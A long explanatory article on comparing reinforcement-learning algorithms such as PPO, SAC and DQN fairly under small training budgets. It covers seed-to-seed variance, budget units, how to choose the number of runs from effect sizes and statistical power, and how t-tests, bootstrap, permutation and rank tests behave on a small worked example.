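# Comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms fairly under small budgets

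## Runs, seeds, budgets and learning curves

Researchers usually argue for a new reinforcement-learning algorithm by training it and an older one on the same tasks and reporting which scored higher. Training is expensive, so they often train each algorithm only a few times. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is now widely used, with results from three training runs per task. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared SAC with its rivals using five runs of each. A higher score in such a comparison may mean that one algorithm is better, but it can also have several other causes.

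The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is what it acts on, such as an Atari game or a simulated walking robot. In the standard formalism, which François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, time moves in discrete steps. In each environment step, the agent takes an action and the environment produces a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and in deep reinforcement learning the weights of a neural network determine it. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as a single game, and the return is the total reward in an episode. Most algorithms internally maximize a discounted return, in which later rewards count for slightly less. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats the discount as part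 of the agent and recommends reporting the undiscounted return when the task itself has no discount.

### From experience to gradient updates

A gradient update adjusts the network's weights once, using a batch of data. Algorithms differ in which data the batch can include.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an on-policy method, which means it learns only from data that its current or very recent policy collected. In the simulated-robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the policy acts for 2,048 steps. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that situation. Updates make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO goes through the 2,048 steps ten times in minibatches of 64, then discards them and collects new ones. After the first update, the data come from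 a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes PPO's updates as nearly on-policy.

DQN (deep Q-network) is off-policy, so it can also learn from old data. It estimates a value Q(s, a): the discounted return to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent take the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one, and store every step in a replay memory of the latest million frames. Each update draws 32 stored steps at random and moves Q(s, a) toward

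r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that followed, s′ the next situation, γ the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. Nothing in this target depends on which policy chose the original action. A stored step therefore stays usable long after the policy has changed.

SAC (soft actor-critic) extends the idea to continuous actions such as joint torques, where an algorithm cannot list every action and pick the best. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimated value, and its objective includes a bonus for randomness. Both networks train on minibatches of 256 stored steps.

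The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) calls it the replay ratio and gives DQN's default as 0.25, or one update per four actions. SAC's default is 1. With the settings above, PPO splits 2,048 steps into 32 minibatches and passes over them ten times, which makes 320 updates and a ratio of about 0.16.

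| Algorithm | Data in an update | Minibatch | Update-to-data ratio | Updates in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | latest 2,048 steps | 64 | 0.16 | about 15,600 |
| DQN | replay memory | 32 | 0.25 | about 25,000 |
| SAC | replay memory | 256 | 1 | about 100,000 |

On-policy algorithms can use each step more than once. PPO uses every step ten times before discarding it, slightly more than DQN's average of eight (32 × 0.25). SAC uses each step 256 times on average.

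In principle, more updates per step let an off-policy algorithm learn more from the same data, but according to *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), naively raising the ratio of updates to steps can make performance worse. The best ratio can differ even between closely related algorithms. In the experiments of *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), a DQN variant with two value functions did better at a ratio of 1/8 than at 1/4, while the older Double DQN gained nothing from the lower ratio.

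### Runs, seeds and curves

A run is one complete training of one algorithm on one task from one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the exploratory actions. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and the agent from a single run to an individual rat in a maze. Agents from different runs differ because they start with different weights and then train on different data. The difference in data compounds because each agent generates its own training data, and a poor policy collects poor data.

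One run is one draw from a distribution of results. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents for 100,000 steps each on Mountain Car, a small task in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The most common return was about −450, but a minority of agents reached about −250, so the mean of about −425 described neither group well.

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training so far. For *Open RL Benchmark*, Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) reviewed the curves in a selection of key papers and found no uniform practice on any aspect. Some authors plot the return during training, including random exploration, while others pause training and measure the policy with exploration off. This choice can matter, as Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC scored higher when they evaluated it without its randomness. The horizontal axis usually shows environment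 steps, though some older papers use updates. The shaded band around a curve may be a standard deviation, half of one, the full range or a confidence interval, and some authors don't say which.

The number used to summarize a learning curve can change which algorithm wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on 49 Atari games with ACER, an actor-critic method that has a replay memory, and with a third algorithm. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when scored by average reward over all of training, which favors fast learning. When the same runs were scored on their last 100 episodes, a measure of final performance, PPO won 19 and ACER 28.

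### What a gap is made of

In an invented example, a researcher trains PPO and SAC on one simulated-control task, with three runs each, and stops every run after 100,000 environment steps. The PPO runs score 150, 300 and 450, and the SAC runs score 700, 1,000 and 1,300. SAC's mean score is 1,000, which is 700 points higher than PPO's mean of 300.

Some notation helps in taking the question apart. Call the training each run is allowed its training budget, T. The score of a run after budget T is a random variable, because the seed is random. Let μ(T) be its mean and σ(T) its standard deviation, the seed-to-seed spread. With subscript 1 for PPO and 2 for SAC,

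observed gap = [μ₂(T) − μ₁(T)] + sampling error.

The bracket is the expected gap, which an unlimited number of runs would reveal. The sampling error averages zero. If the runs are independent, with n₁ of one algorithm and n₂ of the other, its standard deviation is √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂). More seeds reduce this standard deviation but don't change the expected gap. A thousand runs per algorithm would measure the gap at 100,000 steps very precisely, but they wouldn't measure the gap at any larger budget.

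The bracket also depends on T, because two mean learning curves seldom rise in parallel, and the order of the algorithms can even reverse as T changes.

The expected gap also depends on the unit of the budget, because the unit determines which points on the two learning curves are compared. If ρ is an algorithm's update-to-data ratio, then U updates take U/ρ environment steps, so the expected gap at equal updates is μ₂(U/ρ₂) − μ₁(U/ρ₁). At the default settings, 100,000 updates correspond to 100,000 steps of SAC but 640,000 steps of PPO. Equal compute gives a third comparison. For value-based methods, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) takes compute to be proportional to the product of the update-to-data ratio, the model size and the amount of data.

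An algorithm has a separate μ(T) for each choice of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter picks. Schulman and colleagues tried three widths for PPO's probability band and got average scores of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Each figure averages 21 runs, so some of the difference may be chance. With no band or other penalty on large policy changes, the score was −0.39. SAC's published results use a reward scale set separately for each environment: 5 on four tasks, and 10 and 20 on two humanoid tasks. Shah and colleagues warn that tuning and implementation choices can reverse the conclusions of different studies.

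So the 700 points have at least five possible explanations, and several may hold at once:

- Chance favored one side. Seeds alone can produce large gaps.
- The algorithms had unequal training. They took the same number of steps, but one made several times as many updates or used far more compute.
- They had unequal tuning budgets, meaning the number of hyperparameter settings tried and the training spent on each.
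- The runs stopped early. Undertraining means stopping a run while its expected performance would still rise materially with more training, and it can affect one algorithm more than the other.
- One algorithm really is better at this task, in a way that more seeds, equal treatment and longer training would leave standing.

These can also pull in opposite directions, so a small gap is no proof that nothing is going on.

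### Fixed-budget claims and ceiling claims

A fixed-budget claim compares algorithms after a set amount of training, as in "SAC beats PPO after 100,000 steps." A ceiling claim compares the performance their learning curves approach as training continues, as in "SAC beats PPO when both train until they stop improving." Neither is more scientific, but if every step adds wear to a physical robot, the fixed-budget claim may be the only one anybody needs.

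Short runs can support the first claim because they sample μ₁(T) and μ₂(T) directly, at the very T in question. About the ceilings they offer only an extrapolation. How far off that can be is easiest to see in a formula that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted to the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training. Performance R after compute C follows

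R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting performance, A the ceiling, M the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and B the steepness of the rise. Speed and ceiling are separate parameters. Take two methods with the same start and B = 1, and let the slower one have a midpoint M ten times as large. At the faster method's midpoint, the faster one has made half of its eventual gain and the slower one an eleventh. The slower method is behind at that budget even if its ceiling lies five times as far above the start.

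Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of scheduling text generation and weight updates, and found similar ceilings but very different speeds. By contrast, higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61.

A short run may not be enough to estimate the ceiling by fitting such a curve. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated successfully for their stable methods, but their fits generally left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the earliest data made the fits less stable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested S-shaped curves and straight lines in the logarithm of compute, which never level off. Their fits predicted later training better for some training data and test domains than for others.

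An algorithm that fails within its step budget may still succeed with more training. On older control benchmarks, Haarnoja and colleagues report that Trust-PCL failed on most of their tasks within the allotted steps but can eventually solve the easier ones if it runs for longer. Patterson and colleagues suggest looking at the end of the learning curve. If it is still climbing, the experiment has probably measured early learning. This check is not possible for the PPO and SAC example because its six scores are endpoints without curves.

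## How much results differ from seed to seed

A seed fixes the initial weights, the exploratory actions, the stored steps that each update draws on and, in many tasks, the starting position of each episode. Differences between seeds are small at first but can compound, because each agent learns from data it collected itself.

In pendulum-swingup, a simulated task, a weak motor has to swing a pole upright. The motor can't lift the pole in one push, and the agent earns reward only while the pole is near the top. If random actions happen to swing the pole up early in training, PPO has some positive advantages to learn from. The updated policy then reaches the top more often, which produces more such data. If they don't, every action earns zero reward, so the updates have nothing to reinforce and the next batch of data looks much like the last.

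In ordinary supervised learning, the seed also changes the initial weights and the order of the data, but every run learns from the same data set. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained image classifiers 100 times each on two standard data sets and found that test accuracy barely varied between runs. Their reinforcement-learning runs differed far more. This fits the explanation above but doesn't prove it, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

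### Ten identical runs that looked different

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) was an early and influential demonstration of the problem. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO, an on-policy forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the difference between two means with the variation inside the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Henderson and colleagues wrote that it was not uncommon at the time for papers to average fewer than five runs, or to report only the best few of a larger number.

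The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large when the groups don't really differ. These groups certainly don't, so it matters how the researchers chose the split. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the description of the experiment gives no rule for picking one. A p-value of 0.0016 would be very unlikely for a random split, but not for one picked because it looked striking. If the ten scores are spaced like ten typical draws from a normal distribution, comparing the best five with the worst five gives t ≈ 4.2 and p ≈ 0.003. Whatever the scores are, about six of the 126 splits fall among the most extreme 5%.

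Testing along the whole learning curve complicates the p-value further, because neighboring points come from the same runs, and a run that is ahead after a million steps is usually still ahead a little later. If each curve has 100 points and someone treats them all as independent observations, the t-value can grow by a factor of about ten (the square root of 100), from an unremarkable 0.9 to 9.

The published numbers don't fit that mistake, because t = −9.09 from hundreds of observations would give a p-value far below 0.0016. They don't fit a single test of five scores against five either, which would give a p-value below 0.001. Henderson and colleagues describe an average t-test across all of training, so the two figures are probably separate averages over many points on the curves. An average of p-values isn't a p-value, and it still rests on only ten runs. A permutation test, which ranks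 the actual split of those runs among all 126 ways to divide them into two groups of five and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, can't return a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008.

The experiment shows that seeds alone can produce a gap that looks like a difference between algorithms, but measuring how often this happens would take many more runs.

### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

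Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated-control tasks. Of these, 48 came from the DeepMind Control Suite and 11 from another collection built on the same physics engine, MuJoCo. They define a run's performance as its average return over all training episodes, so a slow start lowers the score even if the run finishes well.

Some of the performance distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some were lopsided and some had two separate peaks. A Shapiro–Wilk test, which looks for evidence that data did not come from a normal distribution, rejected normality in about 68% of cases. If all the distributions had been normal, it would have done so in about 5%. Some of the remaining 32% may also depart from normality, but too mildly for 100 runs to reveal it.

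Pendulum-swingup is the clearest case of scores with two peaks. About 30% of the PPO runs failed, with performance near zero, while the rest learned the task. As with the DQN agents on Mountain Car, the mean describes neither group, and reporting the standard deviation with it doesn't help. If 30% of runs scored 0 and 70% scored 800, the mean would be 560 and the standard deviation 367. A band of one standard deviation around the mean would run from 193 to 927, excluding every failed run and extending above every successful one.

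Tanaka and Mahmood propose a range between percentiles instead, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

min-max IPR-90 = (P₉₅ − P₅) / (M − m) × 100%.

P₉₅ and P₅ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of performance across runs, and M and m are the highest and lowest possible returns on the task. Control Suite returns lie between 0 and 1,000, so a value of 30% means the middle 90% of runs span 300 points. The other collection has no fixed limits, so the researchers used the highest and lowest returns in their own experiments. As a rule of thumb, they regard 5% as reasonable because it was the largest value in their supervised-learning experiments.

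None of the four algorithms compared on the Control Suite (PPO, SAC, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2) came close to 5%. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 learn a model of the task and use it to plan ahead.

| Algorithm | Environment steps per run | IPR-90, whole run | IPR-90, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 11% |
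| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 17% |

These are averages over 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because at least one algorithm did badly on each of them even in its 95th-percentile run, and an algorithm whose runs all fail can look consistent. Such failure doesn't explain TD-MPC's narrow range, since its median performance over all 48 tasks in the last 100,000 steps was 49% of the maximum, against 30% for PPO and 32% for SAC.

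The table doesn't compare PPO and SAC on equal terms. PPO trained for ten times as many steps, but at the settings in these experiments it made fewer than half as many gradient updates, about 390,000 against roughly a million. The seed-to-seed spread σ(T), like the mean, depends on the training budget. It can be small before any run has learned much, grow when some runs improve before others, and shrink again if they all reach a similar maximum performance. SAC varied less than PPO at these two budgets, but the order could be different if both trained for 1 million steps or both for 10 million.

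Spread also depends on details of the algorithm. When Tanaka and Mahmood added two kinds of normalization, which keep the signals inside the networks on a steady scale, PPO's results generally became less variable or better overall, while SAC's spread stayed about the same or widened. A spread measured for one version of PPO may therefore not apply to another.

Even when results vary widely from seed to seed, some comparisons are clear because the gap between the algorithms is larger still. On five Atari games, Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, again with 100 runs each and 50 million steps per run. Both varied a lot, with ranges of 24% and 21% over the last 500,000 steps. But Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 61% of the scale, while DQN's 95th percentile averaged 32%. When one algorithm's near-worst runs beat the other's near-best runs,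 even a handful of runs will usually rank the two correctly.

### Standard errors and mean curves

Many papers shade a band of one standard error around the mean learning curve. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It measures how precisely the mean is estimated, so it shrinks toward zero as runs are added, whereas the standard deviation approaches the true spread between runs.

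PPO's standard deviation across seeds averaged about 133 points in the last 100,000 steps, on the Control Suite's scale of 1,000. The corresponding standard error is 59 points with five runs and 13 with 100. Someone who mistakes the standard error for the range of likely outcomes would badly underestimate the risk of training a single agent. Confidence intervals also narrow as runs are added, including the popular ones for the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. They are the right tool for comparing averages, but they don't describe how an individual run is likely to turn out.

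The mean curve can also mislead. If ten runs each jump suddenly from a return of 0 to 800, the first after 100,000 steps, the second after 200,000 and so on up to a million, their mean climbs steadily even though no run improved gradually. Tanaka and Mahmood report that in the pendulum-swingup experiments, both the mean curve and the shaded band showed trends that did not appear in any individual run.

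Their alternative is to rank whole runs by performance and plot actual learning curves, highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and drawing the others faintly behind them. A reader can then see whether a low average comes from slow learning in every run or outright failure in a few. On walker-stand, a task in which a simulated figure must stand up, PPO's runs range from about 200 to 900, while TD-MPC's stay close together.

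Both tools work best with many runs. With only five, the 5th and 95th percentiles are little more than the worst and best scores, and the runs can miss a common kind of failure. If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 0.7ⁿ, or 34% for three runs, 17% for five and 3% for ten. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their method is less accurate with few runs. They still recommend plotting every curve, since five individual curves give more information than a mean and a band.

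### Three seeds against twenty

Adding more seeds later is the easiest way to see how misleading a small number of them can be. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) did this in *CRAX* for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, under a limit. Their simulator runs on graphics processors and is fast enough to make large experiments practical. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, for 500 million steps per run.

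With three seeds, the 95% confidence bands around the learning curves overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the algorithms remained unclear. Tomilin and colleagues measured this uncertainty by dividing half the width of the final score's confidence interval by the mean. Averaged over tasks, algorithms and both reward and cost, this ratio was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. One task, in which a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, reached 382% with two seeds, and without it the average would be closer to 50%.

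Adding seeds narrows the intervals because it gives a better estimate of the mean, but the runs vary as much as before. Tomilin and colleagues say the gain from seeds beyond the fifth is small on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. Whether ten seeds are enough depends on the size of the gap between the algorithms being compared. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on their two easiest tasks but around 30% on three harder ones. Even 20 seeds left intervals of about 30% on the hardest tasks, where the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy.

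On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and later runs gave different results. The researchers could not have detected this from the three-seed interval, which estimates the spread from those same three runs. This pattern would be expected when a minority of runs fail and a small sample happens to miss them.

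### Spread in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained model, so runs usually share most or all of their initial weights. The seed mainly changes the order of the training problems and the answers the model samples during training. Results might therefore vary less from seed to seed than in simulated control, and some evidence supports this.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to solve competitive-programming problems. They ran three versions of the training with three seeds each. After 6,000 training steps, the larger model solved about 62% of the test problems per attempt, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.5 percentage points. The smaller model's standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

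Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Behavior can also vary between seeds even when the overall score is stable. When Zheng and colleagues trained the larger model with the full set of program tests, its overall success rate varied by only 0.2 points, but its rate of wrong or crashing programs on the hard problems was 49.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

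Scores on small tests can vary more from seed to seed. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained a baseline, AutoRefine, and their own extension of GRPO, SD-Search, with five seeds each. For both methods, the average score over seven tests had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.7 points on TriviaQA, which has more than 11,000 questions, but 2.6 to 2.8 points, or roughly three questions, on Bamboogle, which has only 125.

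Averaging over tests can make a comparison much clearer. SD-Search averaged 42.8% and AutoRefine 40.4%. That gap is three times the seed-to-seed standard deviation, and SD-Search scored higher on every seed. Ma and colleagues still advise caution about conclusions from any single test.

So far the randomness has come from training, but evaluating a language model adds randomness of its own. The model usually samples its answers, so one fixed set of weights can score differently each time it takes the same test. Suppose a test has m problems, the model gives k answers to each, and pᵢ is its chance of solving problem i. Then

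variance of the score = variance between training runs + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (k m²),

with the last term averaged over training runs. More answers per problem shrink only that last term. On a test with 30 problems, its square root is at most 9.1 percentage points with one answer per problem and 1.6 points with 32.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examined this second source separately by evaluating already trained models and changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores on two popular mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, shifted by several percentage points. These tests have 30 and 40 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. A new training method can easily appear to gain that much by chance when each model is tested only once.

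Many researchers now average over repeated answers, which reduces evaluation noise but not the variation between training seeds. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a variant called EAPO, using 32 sampled answers per problem. Starting from a base model with 4 billion parameters, GRPO reached 12.5% on AIME 2024 and EAPO 20.2%, a gap much larger than answer sampling could produce. Starting from a stronger model of the same size, EAPO scored 73.5% and the runner-up 73.0%, a difference that sampling alone could easily explain.

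The training settings list a single seed, 42, and 32 answers from one trained model can't show how a second training run would have scored. If training seeds moved AIME scores as much as they moved Bamboogle scores, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, and the 7.7-point lead would be suggestive but not conclusive. EAPO also had the highest average over six mathematics tests for all four starting models that Yeo and colleagues tried, which is stronger evidence because those results come from separate training runs.

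## How many seeds one comparison needs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends mainly on how large the true difference between the algorithms is relative to how much results vary across seeds. With too few runs, a test becomes likely to report a difference when both algorithms have the same mean performance (a false positive) or to miss a difference that exists (a false negative).

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, got a false positive while preparing an example. They compared two sets of five training runs on HalfCheetah, both using the same standard implementation of DDPG, an older off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. A t-test gave p = 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. At that threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between equal algorithms should give a false positive, provided the test's assumptions hold.

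A stricter threshold makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss one real difference in five. Power depends on the number of runs and on the effect size,

ε = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ, where σ = √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2).

At ε = 1, the two means are one seed-to-seed standard deviation apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a random run of the better algorithm beats a random run of the worse one 76% of the time. The better algorithm's run wins 64% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 92% of the time at ε = 2.

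### From effect size to number of runs

Suppose each algorithm gets n runs and both have spread σ. The gap between the two sample means then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). Dividing the observed gap by that number gives a score z. If the algorithms are equal, z lands outside ±1.96 in 5% of experiments, so the test reports a difference whenever it does. If the true effect size is ε, z centers on ε√(n/2) instead of zero. For z to exceed 1.96 with 80% probability, its center must lie another 0.84 higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

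ε√(n/2) = 1.96 + 0.84, which gives n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / ε² ≈ 15.7 / ε².

Halving the effect size ε roughly quadruples the number of runs needed per algorithm, from 4 at ε = 2 to 16 at ε = 1 and 63 at ε = 0.5.

The formula gives too few runs when n is very small because it treats σ as known. The researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs, and the estimate is often much too low. A t-test corrects for this with a higher threshold, which is 2.45 instead of 1.96 for two groups of four and 2.78 for two groups of three. An exact calculation for the t-test gives 64, 17 and 6 runs, so the correction matters only for the largest effect.

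Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, estimated power by simulation. The table shows how often Welch's t-test, which allows unequal spreads, detected a difference between two normal distributions.

| Runs per algorithm | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
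| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

As a rule of thumb, they give about 100 runs for ε = 0.5, 20 for ε = 1 and 5 to 10 for ε = 2. These numbers are higher than the formula's mostly because the simulations covered only a few sample sizes. For example, at ε = 0.5, power passes 80% between 50 and 100 runs, which is consistent with the formula's 63.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With three runs per algorithm, an ordinary t-test requires an observed gap of at least 2.78 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.3 estimated standard deviations. If the true effect size is 1, every significant result overstates it more than twofold, because the observed gap was too large, the estimated standard deviation was too small, or both.

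To use the formula, a researcher needs a value for ε before the main experiment, and one way to get it is a pilot study. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, which explore by adding noise either to their actions or to their network's weights. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and p = 0.1. They calculated that five runs of each would miss a true gap of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19%. (These figures are for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction and needs about a fifth fewer runs than a two-sided test.) With ten runs each, the difference was significant.

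A pilot of five runs is a small sample, so ordinary bad luck can make it underestimate the spread of results by 40%. In one example from Colas and colleagues, this error would lead a researcher to plan for 7 runs when 17 are needed. They therefore recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs in the comparison than the calculation gives.

That is more than most full experiments use. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, counted runs in the deep reinforcement-learning papers at a major 2022 machine-learning conference. Of the 18 papers that used MuJoCo control tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. Choosing the smallest difference that would matter in practice and putting it into the formula takes fewer runs, because only the spread is left to estimate. Earlier work on the same task can often supply that estimate.

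### Two-point gains in language-model training

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to language models trained on one or a few graphics processors. In Verma's experiments, scores varied from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. For a gain of Δ points, the formula becomes

n ≈ 15.7 × (5/Δ)².

It then takes 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 to detect 3 points and 99 to detect 2 points. Verma concludes that, by this calculation, most small gains reported from one or three seeds are based on too few.

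That conclusion depends heavily on the 5-point standard deviation. The code-generation and search experiments in the previous section had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point on their overall scores. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a 2-point gain has an effect size of 2.5, and four runs of each method are enough for 80% power. The same gain can need four seeds per method in one setup and 99 in another, and readers can't tell which applies from a paper that reports a single seed.

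Verma also warns that the formula needs the standard deviation between independent training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the evaluation noise. Reducing evaluation noise does, however, lower the measured spread between runs and therefore the number of seeds needed.

Changing the training setup can have a larger effect on the number of seeds needed. Verma found that a version with 4-bit weights had about a third of the spread of the 16-bit version. Because the number of seeds needed grows with the square of the spread, this cut it from 56 to about 7. However, the comparison then only shows which method is better in the 4-bit setup.

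### Four tests on the same six scores

In the invented example from the first section, three PPO runs score 150, 300 and 450, and three SAC runs score 700, 1,000 and 1,300. Welch's t-test divides the gap between the means by its estimated standard error:

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

The means are 300 and 1,000 and the standard deviations 150 and 300, so the standard error is √(150²/3 + 300²/3) ≈ 194 and t ≈ 3.6. The threshold depends on the degrees of freedom,

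ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)],

which measure how much information there is about the spread. Here ν ≈ 2.9, which gives p ≈ 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 80 to 1,320 points.

The bootstrap treats the observed scores as if they were the whole distribution. It draws three PPO scores at random from the three observed ones, allowing repeats, does the same for SAC, and records the gap between the means. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. In this example it runs from 400 to 1,000, less than half as wide as Welch's interval. The extra precision isn't real, because no bootstrap sample can include a score, such as 0, that none of the original runs produced.

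A permutation test compares the gap under the actual labels with the gap under each of the 20 ways to label three of the six scores as PPO. The actual labeling and the one that swaps the two algorithms give the largest gap, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With three runs per algorithm, this test cannot give a lower p-value, whatever the scores.

Rank tests such as the Mann–Whitney test replace each score with its position from lowest to highest. Every SAC run ranks above every PPO run, so the exact p-value is again 0.10, and it would be the same however large the gap in scores.

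With the same six scores, the difference between the algorithms is significant under Welch's test but not under the permutation or rank test. Welch's test gives a lower p-value because it assumes roughly normal scores. Six runs are too few to confirm that assumption, and scores on many reinforcement-learning tasks violate it. The result is moderate evidence that SAC's mean is higher than PPO's on this task after 100,000 steps. The p-value only addresses chance as an explanation, and it doesn't mean there is a 4% probability that the algorithms are equal. Even a p-value of 0.0001 wouldn't show whether SAC's extra gradient updates caused the gap, whether someone tuned SAC more carefully, or whether PPO would catch up later.

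Many readers skip the test and check whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap. Patterson and colleagues point out that this check has low power. With equal spreads and many runs, the intervals separate only when the gap between the means is 1.4 times the gap that gives p = 0.05 in a t-test. Separate intervals are therefore strong evidence of a difference (p is below about 0.006), but a difference can still be significant when the intervals overlap.

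### SAC and TD3, 192 runs each

To see how such tests behave on real data, Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3, a successor to DDPG, 192 times each on HalfCheetah for 2 million steps. SAC's mean return was higher by about 1,300 points, or 0.93 standard deviations. To measure false positives, they shifted the two sets of scores to the same center, drew a small sample from each and ran every test, repeating this 1,000 times for each sample size. They did the same with normal, skewed and two-peaked artificial distributions.

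The bootstrap had a very high false-positive rate unless each sample contained more than about 40 runs. A 2018 experiment repeatedly split 42 DDPG runs into random groups. With five runs per group, the false-positive rate was around 10% for the bootstrap and slightly above the intended 5% for Welch's test. Welch's test was also among the most reliable in the 2019 experiments, though its rate reached about 10% for some skewed distributions, even with large samples.

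Rank tests had high false-positive rates when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and the rates rose with more runs, although these tests are often recommended for data that aren't normal. The Mann–Whitney test is sensitive to whether a random run of one algorithm tends to outscore a random run of the other. That can be true even when the medians are equal, and the test detects it more reliably with more runs.

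Colas and colleagues also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but the problem seems to be their implementation. In their simulations with two runs per algorithm, the permutation test gave a significant result 30% of the time at ε = 0.5. An exact test could never give a significant result with two runs each, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/3. If two algorithms have identical score distributions, an exact permutation test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for any number of runs.

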